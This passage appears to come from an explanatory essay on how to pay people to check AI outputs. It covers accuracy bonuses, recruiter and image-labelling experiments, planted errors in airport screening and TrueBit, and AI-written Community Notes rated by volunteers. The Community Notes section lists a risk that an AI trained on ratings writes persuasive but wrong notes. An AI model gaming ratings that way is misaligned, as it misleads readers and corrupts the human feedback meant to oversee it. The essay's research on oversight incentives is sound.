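| Weaker AI and a checker | $2.21 | $2.50 | $4.71 |
| Better AI alone | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Better AI and a checker | $11.10 | $0.50 | $11.60 |

Using the better AI with a checker is the most expensive arrangement because the company can't see how much effort the checker makes. If it could, this arrangement would be by far the cheapest. The order of the middle three rows depends on the numbers used. In this example, an AI that is wrong on fewer than about 0.9% of items is cheapest to use without a checker, so as the technology improves, there is no longer a reason to wait or to use a weaker AI.

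The idea of deliberately limiting an AI's reliability is older than Bastani and Cachon's paper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) credits Athey and colleagues with the argument that an organisation may invest less in its AI's reliability when it needs people to keep gathering information themselves.

### Can a cleverer payment rule help?

A bonus for each correct item is one way to pay for accuracy, and Yin and colleagues asked whether any other way avoids the problem. In their model, a worker chooses an effort level e, which imposes a burden c(e) on her and gives her a chance q(e) of catching an AI error. As she works harder, each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last and improves her chance of catching an error by no more than the last did. She knows the payment rule and the AI's error rate, and she weighs the burden of effort against μ, the value she places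 on money. Her pay can never be negative.

If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items and workers don't mind risk, average pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the buyer wants. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this. Yin and colleagues' more general theorem covers any rule that depends only on which items are correct and never pays less for more correct items. Average pay must then be at least

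μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

where μ⁻¹ turns the worker's valuation back into an amount of money. They count gold questions, random spot checks and pay for agreeing with other workers among the rules it covers.

This minimum also grows without limit as the AI's error rate p falls, but much more slowly. When p falls from 1% to 0.1%, 1/p rises tenfold, while log(1/p) rises by half. The required pay rises faster if workers dislike risk. For someone to whom $400 is worth only twice as much as $100, the minimum would rise by a factor of 2.25. The theorem therefore does not exclude payment rules that cost far less than a bonus per item.

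The buyer could pay only for batches with no errors. If the AI is wrong on 1% of items, a careful checker gets every item in a batch of 100 right 90% of the time, while someone who accepts every AI answer does so 37% of the time. Checking the batch takes $10 of effort, so a bonus of about $19 is enough to make careful checking worthwhile if the buyer verifies every batch. If the buyer verifies one batch in 20, the bonus must be 20 times as large. Either way, average pay is about 17 cents per item instead of $11.10.

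If the AI's error rate then falls to 0.1%, average pay for the same batch size rises to $1.16 per item, but judging 1,000 items together brings it back to 17 cents. The conclusion that pay must grow without limit therefore seems to depend on batches staying the same size, which is a reasonable assumption in practice. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 items take more than eight hours, and few people would stake a day's pay on not missing anything. The buyer would also need a nearly perfect answer key. If the key were wrong on 1% of items, a careful checker would lose the bonus for a batch of 100 about two times in three.

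Ordinary gold questions have the same weakness as spot checks, because the AI usually gets them right too. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an AI with a 1% error rate will get a perfect score on ten gold questions about 90% of the time.

### Pride, dismissal and liability

The theorem treats pay as the only reason people might be careful. The most obvious motive it omits is professional pride, but that may not last. A checker who dislikes approving work she hasn't read will keep reading however good the AI is, but one who enjoys catching mistakes will lose motivation as they become rarer. If catching a mistake is worth $5 to the second checker, checking an item is worth 45 cents to her when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only 4.5 cents when it is wrong 1% of the time, which is less than the 10 cents it costs her. Bastani and Cachon don't expect professional norms alone to sustain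 attention when the AI rarely fails.

The threat of dismissal would be a weaker incentive than it first appears, because careful checkers could be dismissed too. For the expert in the earlier section on hired professionals, losing ten weeks of work would cost $8,000, far more than a $222 bonus. But careful checkers miss one AI error in ten. If a company re-examined 5% of items and dismissed anyone found to have missed an error, a careful person who checked 960 items a day would last about 21 working days on average, and someone who accepted everything would last about two. Even the careful checker couldn't count on ten weeks of work. The job is also worth keeping only if it pays more than the alternatives, and the company has to fund that difference.

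Liability can motivate careful checking even when the employer never re-examines the work, because a patient or client may discover an error. If a missed error would cost a doctor $20,000 on average, checking is worth $180 a case to the doctor when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. When the AI is wrong once in 10,000 cases, checking is worth only $1.80, which may not cover the doctor's time. A crowdworker who confirms boxes around pedestrians is unlikely to face a lawsuit.

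The theorem also assumes that checkers keep their skill, but people who rarely practise may get worse at spotting errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on liability and human backup for AI, gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to avoid losing skill:

required share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast they forget when they leave cases to the AI. If φ is ten times γ, the required share is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 91% when it fails on 1%. For radiologists, the paper's estimate is more than nine cases in ten. The required share would be lower if people also learned from checking correct answers, but it would still rise as the AI improved unless they learned as much from correct answers as from failures. Any loss of skill raises the cost of oversight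 further. A checker who catches only 45% of errors needs a bonus of $444, twice as much as before.

Workers may also misjudge the AI. A checker who believes it is wrong 5% of the time, when the true rate is 1%, will check for a bonus of $44. One who overrates the AI will stop checking too soon. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide their time between projects. In the model, a better AI can make the combined results worse over some range if workers overrate it, but it always helps if they judge it accurately. Telling workers the true error rate is therefore useful when they trust the AI too much, but it may reduce their effort when they trust it too little.

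Workers who differ only slightly may behave very differently. Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show this for people who decide how much to delegate to AI and how carefully to verify the results. In the example above, a worker who catches 90% of errors needs a bonus of $222, and one who catches 80% needs $250. If the company pays $230, the first checks everything and the second checks nothing. The company could easily think the two differ in character when they are responding to the pay.

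### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on this question, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, predates the contracting paradox. He hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour at their usual rates, which averaged about $40, and offered each a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which choices were correct.

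Some recruiters worked without AI. The others got recommendations from an AI that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and they knew which kind they had. The first 12 applications were for practice. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed its advice less often. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in how often their decisions were right was not statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one.

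The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a better AI reduces effort, but weak evidence that it reduces accuracy. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Those words, rather than the AI's quality, may have changed how hard people worked. Every recruiter was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would have kept them attentive.

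More damagingly, Collins points out that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had accepted all its advice. They lost about 11 percentage points by overruling it. The theory above assumes that a checker either corrects an error or leaves the label alone, but real checkers also change correct labels to wrong ones. If an AI is wrong on 1% of items and a checker corrects 90% of those errors, spoiling one correct label in 110 cancels out the whole benefit. A bonus that made people intervene more could then reduce accuracy.

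In a study of hundreds of radiologists, those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and didn't account for it often using the same information they did. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but also responded too little to its predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement.

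### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether a different bonus could make people rely on AI less. Their model gives a person a choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem herself. She earns γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong, and solving the problem costs her λ in effort. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and she is right with probability P_H, accepting pays at least as well when

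P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and thinking costs 1p. Someone who would be right 80% of the time by thinking should accept the advice of any AI that is right more than about 63% of the time. Thinking would cost her more than the extra accuracy would earn, so accepting the advice is rational and doesn't mean she trusts the AI too much.

The model's remedy is a bonus of λ / P_H (1.25p in this example) for each problem she solves correctly by herself. On average, the bonus exactly repays her effort, so she should accept the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as her own.

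Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people on Prolific, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Each person saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose one of 16 categories. There were 60 people in each of three groups:

- The standard group earned 6p for every correct answer.
- The fixed-bonus group earned 3p for a correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves.
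- The targeted-bonus group earned 3p for a correct answer, plus 6p for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

The most anyone could earn from the images was £1.80 in every group.

| Result | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
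| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but people gamed the fixed one. They could read the AI's answer, click to solve the image themselves and enter the same answer to collect the extra 3p. Some matching answers must have been honest, since people who solve an image will often agree with a correct AI. But one participant admitted that even when the AI was right, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus". The targeted bonus gave people fewer chances to do this because it didn't apply when the AI was confident.

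Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy, especially where people usually beat the AI. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than their significance tests suggest. They report an overall improvement of 0.09 standard deviations, with a p-value below 0.001. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally be about half a standard error, well within chance. Even the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The changes in reliance and gaming are far too large for this concern to apply to them.

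The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person under the targeted bonus, compared with 16 under standard pay and 17 under the fixed bonus. A buyer who wanted the most correct labels in five minutes would have done slightly worse with the targeted bonus. That bonus would make more sense where one wrong label does a lot of damage.

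Neither experiment used an AI that was almost always right. Experiments with such an AI are difficult because it makes so few errors. If Dell'Acqua's better AI had been wrong on 1% of applications, nearly three-quarters of the recruiters would have seen no errors in the 32 applications that counted. The claim that the necessary bonus rises steeply therefore rests on theory, while the experiments support the more modest claim that people respond to the reward for thinking.

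### AI with predictable weak spots

Bastani and Cachon suggest choosing AI that is reliably good at some tasks and reliably bad at others, so that people know when to pay attention. Cachon says that knowing when to trust the AI is a third skill, alongside reviewing and fixing its work.

The savings can be very large. Suppose the AI with a 1% error rate makes all its errors on a recognisable 5% of items, such as photographs taken at night. Its error rate on those is 20%, so a bonus of $11 per checked item is enough, and careful checkers earn an average of 54 cents for each night photograph. The company can accept the AI's labels for everything else. The pay averages less than 3 cents per item across all items, instead of $11.10, and the final labels are just as accurate. The company saves because it pays for fewer checks and because each check is much more likely to find an error.

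Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar recommendation from their experiments. The best policy they found was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, so most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

This depends on knowing where the AI makes errors. If a tenth of its errors were in daytime photographs, nobody would catch those, and the share of wrong labels would almost double, from 0.10% to 0.19%. The consequences are worse when a company uses the labels to measure the AI. On the items nobody checks, the AI's answer becomes the ground truth, so its confident mistakes count as correct. The company therefore still needs people to check some of the confident answers, where errors are rarest and paying people to be careful costs the most.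 Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant wrong suggestions among the real ones, so that checkers see errors more often.

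## Planting known errors to keep checkers working

At many airport security checkpoints, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Many countries require this system, known as Threat Image Projection, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Agencies mainly use it to train and monitor screeners, and a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain.

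Engineers have proposed a similar remedy for computers that check one another's calculations, and Yin and colleagues have turned it into a payment scheme for labellers.

### Why people miss rare targets

Planted threats may help even if they don't affect pay, because they make targets less rare, and people miss rare targets more often. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

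Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

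Professionals have the same problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed far more of the cancers during ordinary work than in that session.

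Haste is part of the reason people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can often fix a miss if they are allowed to correct their last response. But in later experiments with realistic luggage X-rays, letting people correct mistakes did not remove the effect.

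Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). They found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. People don't become reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. The size of the effect is uncertain because the smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and because Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the eligible results.

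Someone who checks an AI with a 1% error rate works under much the same conditions. A bonus may persuade her to look longer, but she may still dismiss a real error because she doesn't expect to see one.

### Whether planted targets help

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets in 2007, and only one led people to find more of them. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms, which matter in labelling because each one turns a correct label into a wrong one.

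Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets out instead. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Half of the students did 250 ordinary searches with 50 planted Ts mixed in. Only 10% of the ordinary searches contained a T, but students found more of these Ts when the session included planted ones, and false alarms stayed very rare. In a later experiment with 32 students and two target letters, planting raised the share of ordinary targets students found from 68% to 76%. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

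However, the benefit did not spread to other targets. When students looked for both Ts and Os but Becker and colleagues planted only one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students first looked at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often in planted trials. If a buyer plants only badly placed boxes, labellers may get no better at noticing pedestrians with no box.

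Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a larger effect when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find. A buyer should therefore give checkers feedback on planted errors without confirming every item that had no error.

Money also helps. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. A buyer might therefore gain more by planting errors more often than by raising the bonus.

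*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case. Planting could still be attractive because it adds less work than a second reader, who doubles it. About 0.5% of breast screening scans show cancer, and a clinic could raise that share to 5% by adding about five planted cancer scans to every 100 real ones.

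The benefit of planted threats at airports is less clear. Becker and colleagues describe better detection of real threats only as a possible benefit of the airport system. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, but there is no comparison group to show whether screeners would do even worse without planted threats. An agency could find out by varying the number of planted threats between checkpoints and sending undercover testers through every checkpoint.

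### The verifier's dilemma

Owners of computers that check one another's work have a reason to skip the checks. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central authority. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a version in which computers called miners race to add the next batch of transactions, and the winner earns a reward. The other miners are supposed to check the batch without pay, although this slows them down in the next race.

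Luu and colleagues named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. According to Teutsch and Reitwießner, it temporarily derailed the entire Bitcoin network that July. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) simulated another blockchain, Ethereum, and found a small effect that would grow with batch size.

The problem appears in a small game where a solver gets $2 for a calculation that costs $1 to do. The solver can also make up an answer for free, but loses a $5 deposit if the verifier discovers this. Checking costs the verifier $1, and she earns $5 for finding a wrong answer.

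| | Verifier checks | Verifier approves without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Solver does the calculation | Solver gains $1, verifier loses $1 | Solver gains $1, verifier gains nothing |
| Solver makes up an answer | Solver loses $5, verifier gains $4 | Solver gains $2, verifier gains nothing |

If the solver always does the calculation, the verifier saves $1 by not checking. If she never checks, the solver does better by making up answers. Then she earns more by checking, and the solver goes back to honest work. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves more generally that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule can produce a stable outcome in which the solver is always honest and the verifiers always check.

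In the only stable outcome of this game, the solver makes up one answer in five and the verifier checks one in seven. Raising the reward for finding a wrong answer from $5 to $100 reduces made-up answers to one in 100, but the verifier still checks only one in seven. *Flow* (2019), a paper on another blockchain, points out that adding verifiers doesn't solve the problem either, because each has the same reason to approve without checking.

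### TrueBit's forced errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed a system called TrueBit for buying long calculations from strangers. They reasoned that paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly, and that paying them for finding errors works only if they expect to find some. TrueBit therefore pays checkers for finding errors and forces the solver to submit a wrong answer on about one task in 1,000, so that there are errors to find.

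The process has four steps:

1. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and publishes a digital fingerprint of each so that neither can change later.
2. A random number determines which answer the solver must submit. It combines a secret number that the solver fixed in advance with data from the next batch of transactions, so the solver can't choose the outcome and verifiers can't predict it.
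3. Verifiers decide whether to challenge the answer, and only then does the solver reveal the secret number.
4. If the error was a forced one, the challengers share a jackpot and the buyer receives the right answer from step 1.

The jackpot for finding a forced error has to pay for all the checks that found nothing. If a check costs 10 cents and one task in 1,000 contains a forced error, the jackpot must be at least $100.

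A prize this large attracts cheats, such as a verifier who poses as several people to collect several shares. To deter this, if k people challenge the same answer, each gets the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1). Two challengers get half each and three get a quarter each, so nobody gains by using extra identities. An attacker could still challenge a forced error 100 times to shrink the jackpot to almost nothing, hoping that honest verifiers give up. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that verifiers choose tasks at random and judge their prospects by the number of active verifiers instead of by recent jackpots.

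Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that for this protection the buyer would have to pay a verification fee of 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation, partly because people dislike irregular pay.

TrueBit also has a procedure for settling disputes. When a solver and a challenger disagree, they can repeatedly halve the calculation until they find the first step on which their results differ, and the whole network then checks that step. This takes about 30 rounds for a calculation with a billion steps. No such procedure can settle whether a comment is hateful, so buyers of labels should plant errors only where the right answer is clear.

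### A bonus for planted errors

Yin and colleagues apply the idea to people who check AI labels. The buyer plants a wrong suggestion in each item with probability ρ and pays a bonus b if the labeller corrects it. Real AI errors earn no bonus. The labeller's effort e, its cost c(e), her chance q(e) of catching an error and the value μ she places on money are as in the previous section, so her expected gain per item is

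ρ × μ(b) × q(e) − c(e)

She works harder until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in:

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much slightly more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is the extra cost of that effort. The AI's error rate does not appear in the condition, because the bonus depends only on planted errors and the buyer decides how common those are. The labeller must choose her effort before she knows whether an item contains a planted error, so she checks the real suggestions just as carefully.

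In the running example, a careful check costs 10 cents and catches 90% of errors. If the buyer plants errors in 5% of items, checking pays when

b ≥ 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.90) = $2.22

This bonus is enough whether the AI is wrong on 1% of items or one in a million. The accuracy bonus in the previous section was $222 at a 1% error rate. Average pay falls even more sharply, from $11.10 per item to 10 cents, because someone who accepts every suggestion now earns nothing.

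The bonus has to be somewhat higher if labellers can choose how carefully to check, instead of only checking fully or not at all. If catching every error costs 10 cents of effort and catching half of them costs a quarter of that, the bonus needed for a 90% catch rate is $3.60. Average pay is then about 16 cents per item.

The buyer could plant fewer errors and pay more for each. At TrueBit's rate of one in 1,000, the bonus would be $111, and average pay would still be 10 cents per item. But a careful labeller would have a 41% chance of earning no bonus on 1,000 items, and the laboratory results suggest she would also miss more errors.

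The model covers only labellers who accept a suggestion or correct a real mistake, so it leaves out one way of cheating. If the labels are yes or no, a labeller can fix every planted error without reading anything by reversing every suggestion. She earns 11 cents per item and ruins almost every label. TrueBit prevents this by taking the deposit of anyone who makes a false challenge. A buyer of labels could include suggestions known to be correct as gold questions and deduct money when a labeller changes them. If these made up 5% of items, a deduction of $2.22 for each one changed would cancel the gain from reversing everything.

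### Using checked labels to correct an AI's average

Buyers often want labels to estimate an average, such as the share of comments that are bad, which doesn't require a person to check every item. In prediction-powered inference, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, the AI labels everything and people label a random sample. The average difference between the AI's labels and people's labels on that sample shows how far to correct the AI's overall average.

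Suppose an AI labels 10,000 comments and calls 30% of them bad. People then label a random sample of 500 of those comments. On the sample, the AI calls 31% bad and people call 28% bad, so the AI's figure is about three points too high and the corrected estimate is 27%. If the AI and the people disagree on 5% of comments, the margin of error is about two points, compared with about four using the 500 human labels alone. The method works well when the AI is accurate, because the sample is needed only to measure the AI's mistakes.

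This assumes that the human labels are right. Yin and colleagues adapt the method to labellers who see the AI's suggestion and miss some of its errors. They also build on work by Zrnic and Candès (2024), who send people more of the items on which the AI is likely to be wrong. The estimate is the average, over all items, of

AI's label + (labeller's label − AI's label) / (π × (1 − ρ) × q)

The second part applies only to items that a labeller checked and that had no planted error. For the rest, the formula uses the AI's label alone. Each number in the divisor makes up for something missing:

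- π is the chance that the buyer sent the item to a labeller. An item with a 10% chance stands for ten similar ones.
- 1 − ρ makes up for the checked items that the formula leaves out because they contained planted errors.
- q is the share of AI errors that labellers catch. If they catch 90%, each correction stands for slightly more than one error.

Suppose the buyer sends a random 10% of the 10,000 comments to labellers and plants errors in 5% of those. Among the checked comments without planted errors, labellers change 34 labels from "bad" to "fine" and none from "fine" to "bad". Each change represents 1 / (0.10 × 0.95 × 0.90), or 11.7, comments, so about 398 of the AI's 3,000 "bad" labels were wrong. The corrected share of "bad" comments is 26%.

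The buyer can get a more precise estimate for the same money by varying π, the probability of sending an item to a labeller, from item to item. Under Yin and colleagues' assumptions, if the AI is four times as likely to be wrong on one yes/no item as on another, the buyer should be twice as likely to send the first to a labeller. In their simplest model, with a given planting rate, the buyer does best by spending as much on bonuses as on flat pay.

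### Savings in simulations

Yin and colleagues report that their method cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% in a test that used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate public approval of the candidates' messages after the 2020 US presidential election. They report a cut of about 70% in a second test, which measured how a chemical change in proteins relates to a structural feature predicted by the AI system AlphaFold.

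No people did the labelling in these tests. Both datasets already contained the right answers, and software corrected each AI error with a probability that depended on the effort the model predicted. One of the three rival methods also concentrated on items where the AI was uncertain, so the savings probably come mostly from paying less for effort. The savings are therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about how people respond to pay.

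The researchers also simulated labellers who responded less to the bonus than the buyer expected, making only 25–75% of the expected effort. The method still gave narrower margins of error than its rivals. But a narrow margin is useful only if the estimate is accurate, which requires the buyer to know q. If the labellers in the earlier example caught 60% of errors instead of 90%, they would change about 23 labels. A buyer who still assumed 90% would estimate 269 wrong labels when the true number was 400, and the final share would be 1.3 points too high.

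Planted errors can measure q, the labellers' catch rate. If labellers catch 45 out of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 90%, with a margin of about eight points either side. This works only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones.

Yin and colleagues have in mind uses such as content moderation and medical review. A first experiment with people could be small. Researchers could take items with known answers, pay two groups the same average amount and plant errors in only one group's items. If planting raised the share of real AI errors that people caught from 50% to 90%, about 20 real errors per group would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the AI were wrong on 1% of items, each group would have to check about 2,000 items to see that many errors.

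### Planted errors that look different from real ones

Like gold questions, planted errors work less well if labellers can pick them out, but Yin and colleagues show that the incentive disappears completely only if labellers can always do so. If the true planting rate is 5% but labellers believe an ordinary item has a 4% chance of containing a planted error, the necessary bonus rises from $2.22 to $2.78. In a simulation with this degree of suspicion, the method did somewhat worse but still outperformed the alternatives.

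The safest errors to plant are mistakes the AI has actually made, because a labeller can't identify one as planted without finding the mistake. Artificial errors are easier to produce but harder to get right. If the buyer slightly shifts the box drawn around a pedestrian, a careful labeller may reasonably accept it, but anyone will notice a large shift.

Yin and colleagues argue that obvious errors do less damage in work such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes more effort than fixing it. This is true only if finding the planted mistakes takes as much care as finding the real ones. A planted spelling mistake gives checkers no reason to verify a date. Becker and colleagues' experiment with Ts and Os suggests the same problem would arise even among people trying their best.

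Reusing past mistakes has a related weakness, because the buyer can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already caught. If every checker overlooks a kind of error, the buyer will never plant it, and labellers will have no special reason to look for it.

### Costs, leaks and fairness to labellers

Yin and colleagues' budget includes a fixed cost for each planted error, but real mistakes become more expensive to collect as the AI improves. If checkers catch 90% of the AI's errors, they have to check about 5,600 items to find 50 mistakes when the AI is wrong on 1% of items, and about 56,000 when it is wrong on 0.1%. The AI's error rate still affects the cost of the scheme, though it no longer affects the bonus. The buyer can show the same 50 mistakes to many labellers, as long as the labellers don't tell each other about them, but a newer model may no longer make mistakes of that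 kind.

Artificial errors become easier to make as the AI improves. If an AI is right on 99% of yes/no items, reversing one of its suggestions produces a wrong answer 99% of the time, so the buyer can plant errors without knowing the right answers. When the reversed suggestion is right, a careful labeller will accept it and miss a bonus she might otherwise have earned. With a 5% planting rate, this happens on only one item in 2,000.

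The buyer also has to keep planted errors out of the finished data. If 5% of items contain a planted error and labellers miss a tenth of these, 0.5% of all labels will be wrong because of the planting. At the same miss rate, an AI with a 1% error rate would leave only 0.1% of labels wrong. Yin and colleagues' formula leaves out the items with planted errors, and a buyer who wants a complete set of labels can restore the original suggestions. A hospital would have to make sure that planted scans never entered a real patient's record.

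The buyer can tell labellers that some errors are planted. In the model, labellers respond to the bonus because they know the planting rate and the payment rule, and the buyer conceals only which items contain planted errors. Yin and colleagues recommend fair wages and transparent policies.

Labellers could still lose money unfairly. A labeller who accepts a box that the buyer has moved by a few pixels may have done nothing wrong, but she loses $2.22 and may never find out why. The buyer could reveal the planted errors after each batch and let labellers dispute them, but it could not then safely reuse those errors with the same people.

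## Volunteers who rate AI-written fact-checks on X

Community Notes relies on volunteers to correct misleading posts on X. One volunteer writes a short note with sources, and others rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note under the post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Twitter, now X, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced or tested similar features.

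Since September 2025, AI models have also written notes, but only people can rate them. These ratings are labels that decide which AI-written notes the public sees and help train the AI that writes later ones. Raters are unpaid, and a single rating rarely changes the outcome, as with votes on Chatbot Arena.

### How the algorithm looks for agreement

X counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for numbers that make this formula fit the ratings as closely as possible:

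r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- r is the rating that user u gives to note n.
- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. Their product raises the rating if the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it if they lean in opposite directions.
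- i_n is how helpful the note seems after allowing for everything else. This is the note's score.

X estimates these numbers from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. A note needs a score of at least 0.4 to appear under the post. X classes a note as not helpful if it scores below −0.05, and most of the rest stay in the "needs more ratings" category.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and f_u is −1 for people on the left and +1 for people on the right. Two notes get 100 ratings each:

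| | Ratings from the left | Ratings from the right | Plain average | Viewpoint (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90, averaging 0.9 | 10, averaging 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 50, averaging 0.8 | 50, averaging 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.9 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.1 for raters on the right, which matches their ratings. Note A has the higher average rating, but its support comes almost entirely from one side, so X shows only note B.

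The algorithm also pulls all scores towards zero, especially those of notes with few ratings. Suppose this pull is as strong as two extra ratings that imply a score of zero. Note B would then score only 0.375 after ten ratings and would need 16 to reach 0.4. A good note can therefore fail just because too few people rate it.

### The proposal to let AI write while people judge

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed that both people and AI models submit notes to the same pool, but that only people rate them. Several of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X. The group argues that people trust the system because of who rates the notes, not who writes them. AI could write faster and cover obscure claims, while people could concentrate on breaking news and subjects they know well.

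The ratings would also train the AI. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and software would combine these predictions into an expected score, i_n. The AI would then learn to write notes with high expected scores.

Li and colleagues list four risks:

- AI trained to earn high ratings might write persuasive notes that are wrong, and might find convincing evidence for almost any claim.
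- Human writers might lose interest if AI writes most of the notes, and raters might then leave too.
- AI notes might all settle into the same bland, inoffensive style.
- There might be more notes than raters can handle.

One proposal for helping raters is to have one AI criticise a note while another defends it, so that raters can weigh the arguments instead of evaluating the note from scratch. X could also reuse an approved note when the same claim reappears.

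X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. It is also testing collaborative notes, in which an AI drafts a note and people's feedback helps improve it. These notes are the subject of *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Explaining what is wrong with a note takes more effort than rating it.

### Most notes never get a verdict

Ratings were scarce before AI began writing notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes written since January 2024 had the status "helpful" and 87.1% still had the status "needs more ratings".

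The name of that category exaggerates the shortage of ratings. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, explains that the category also includes notes with plenty of ratings but support from only one side. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's team. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. The other 46% had enough in principle but had not won broad enough support.

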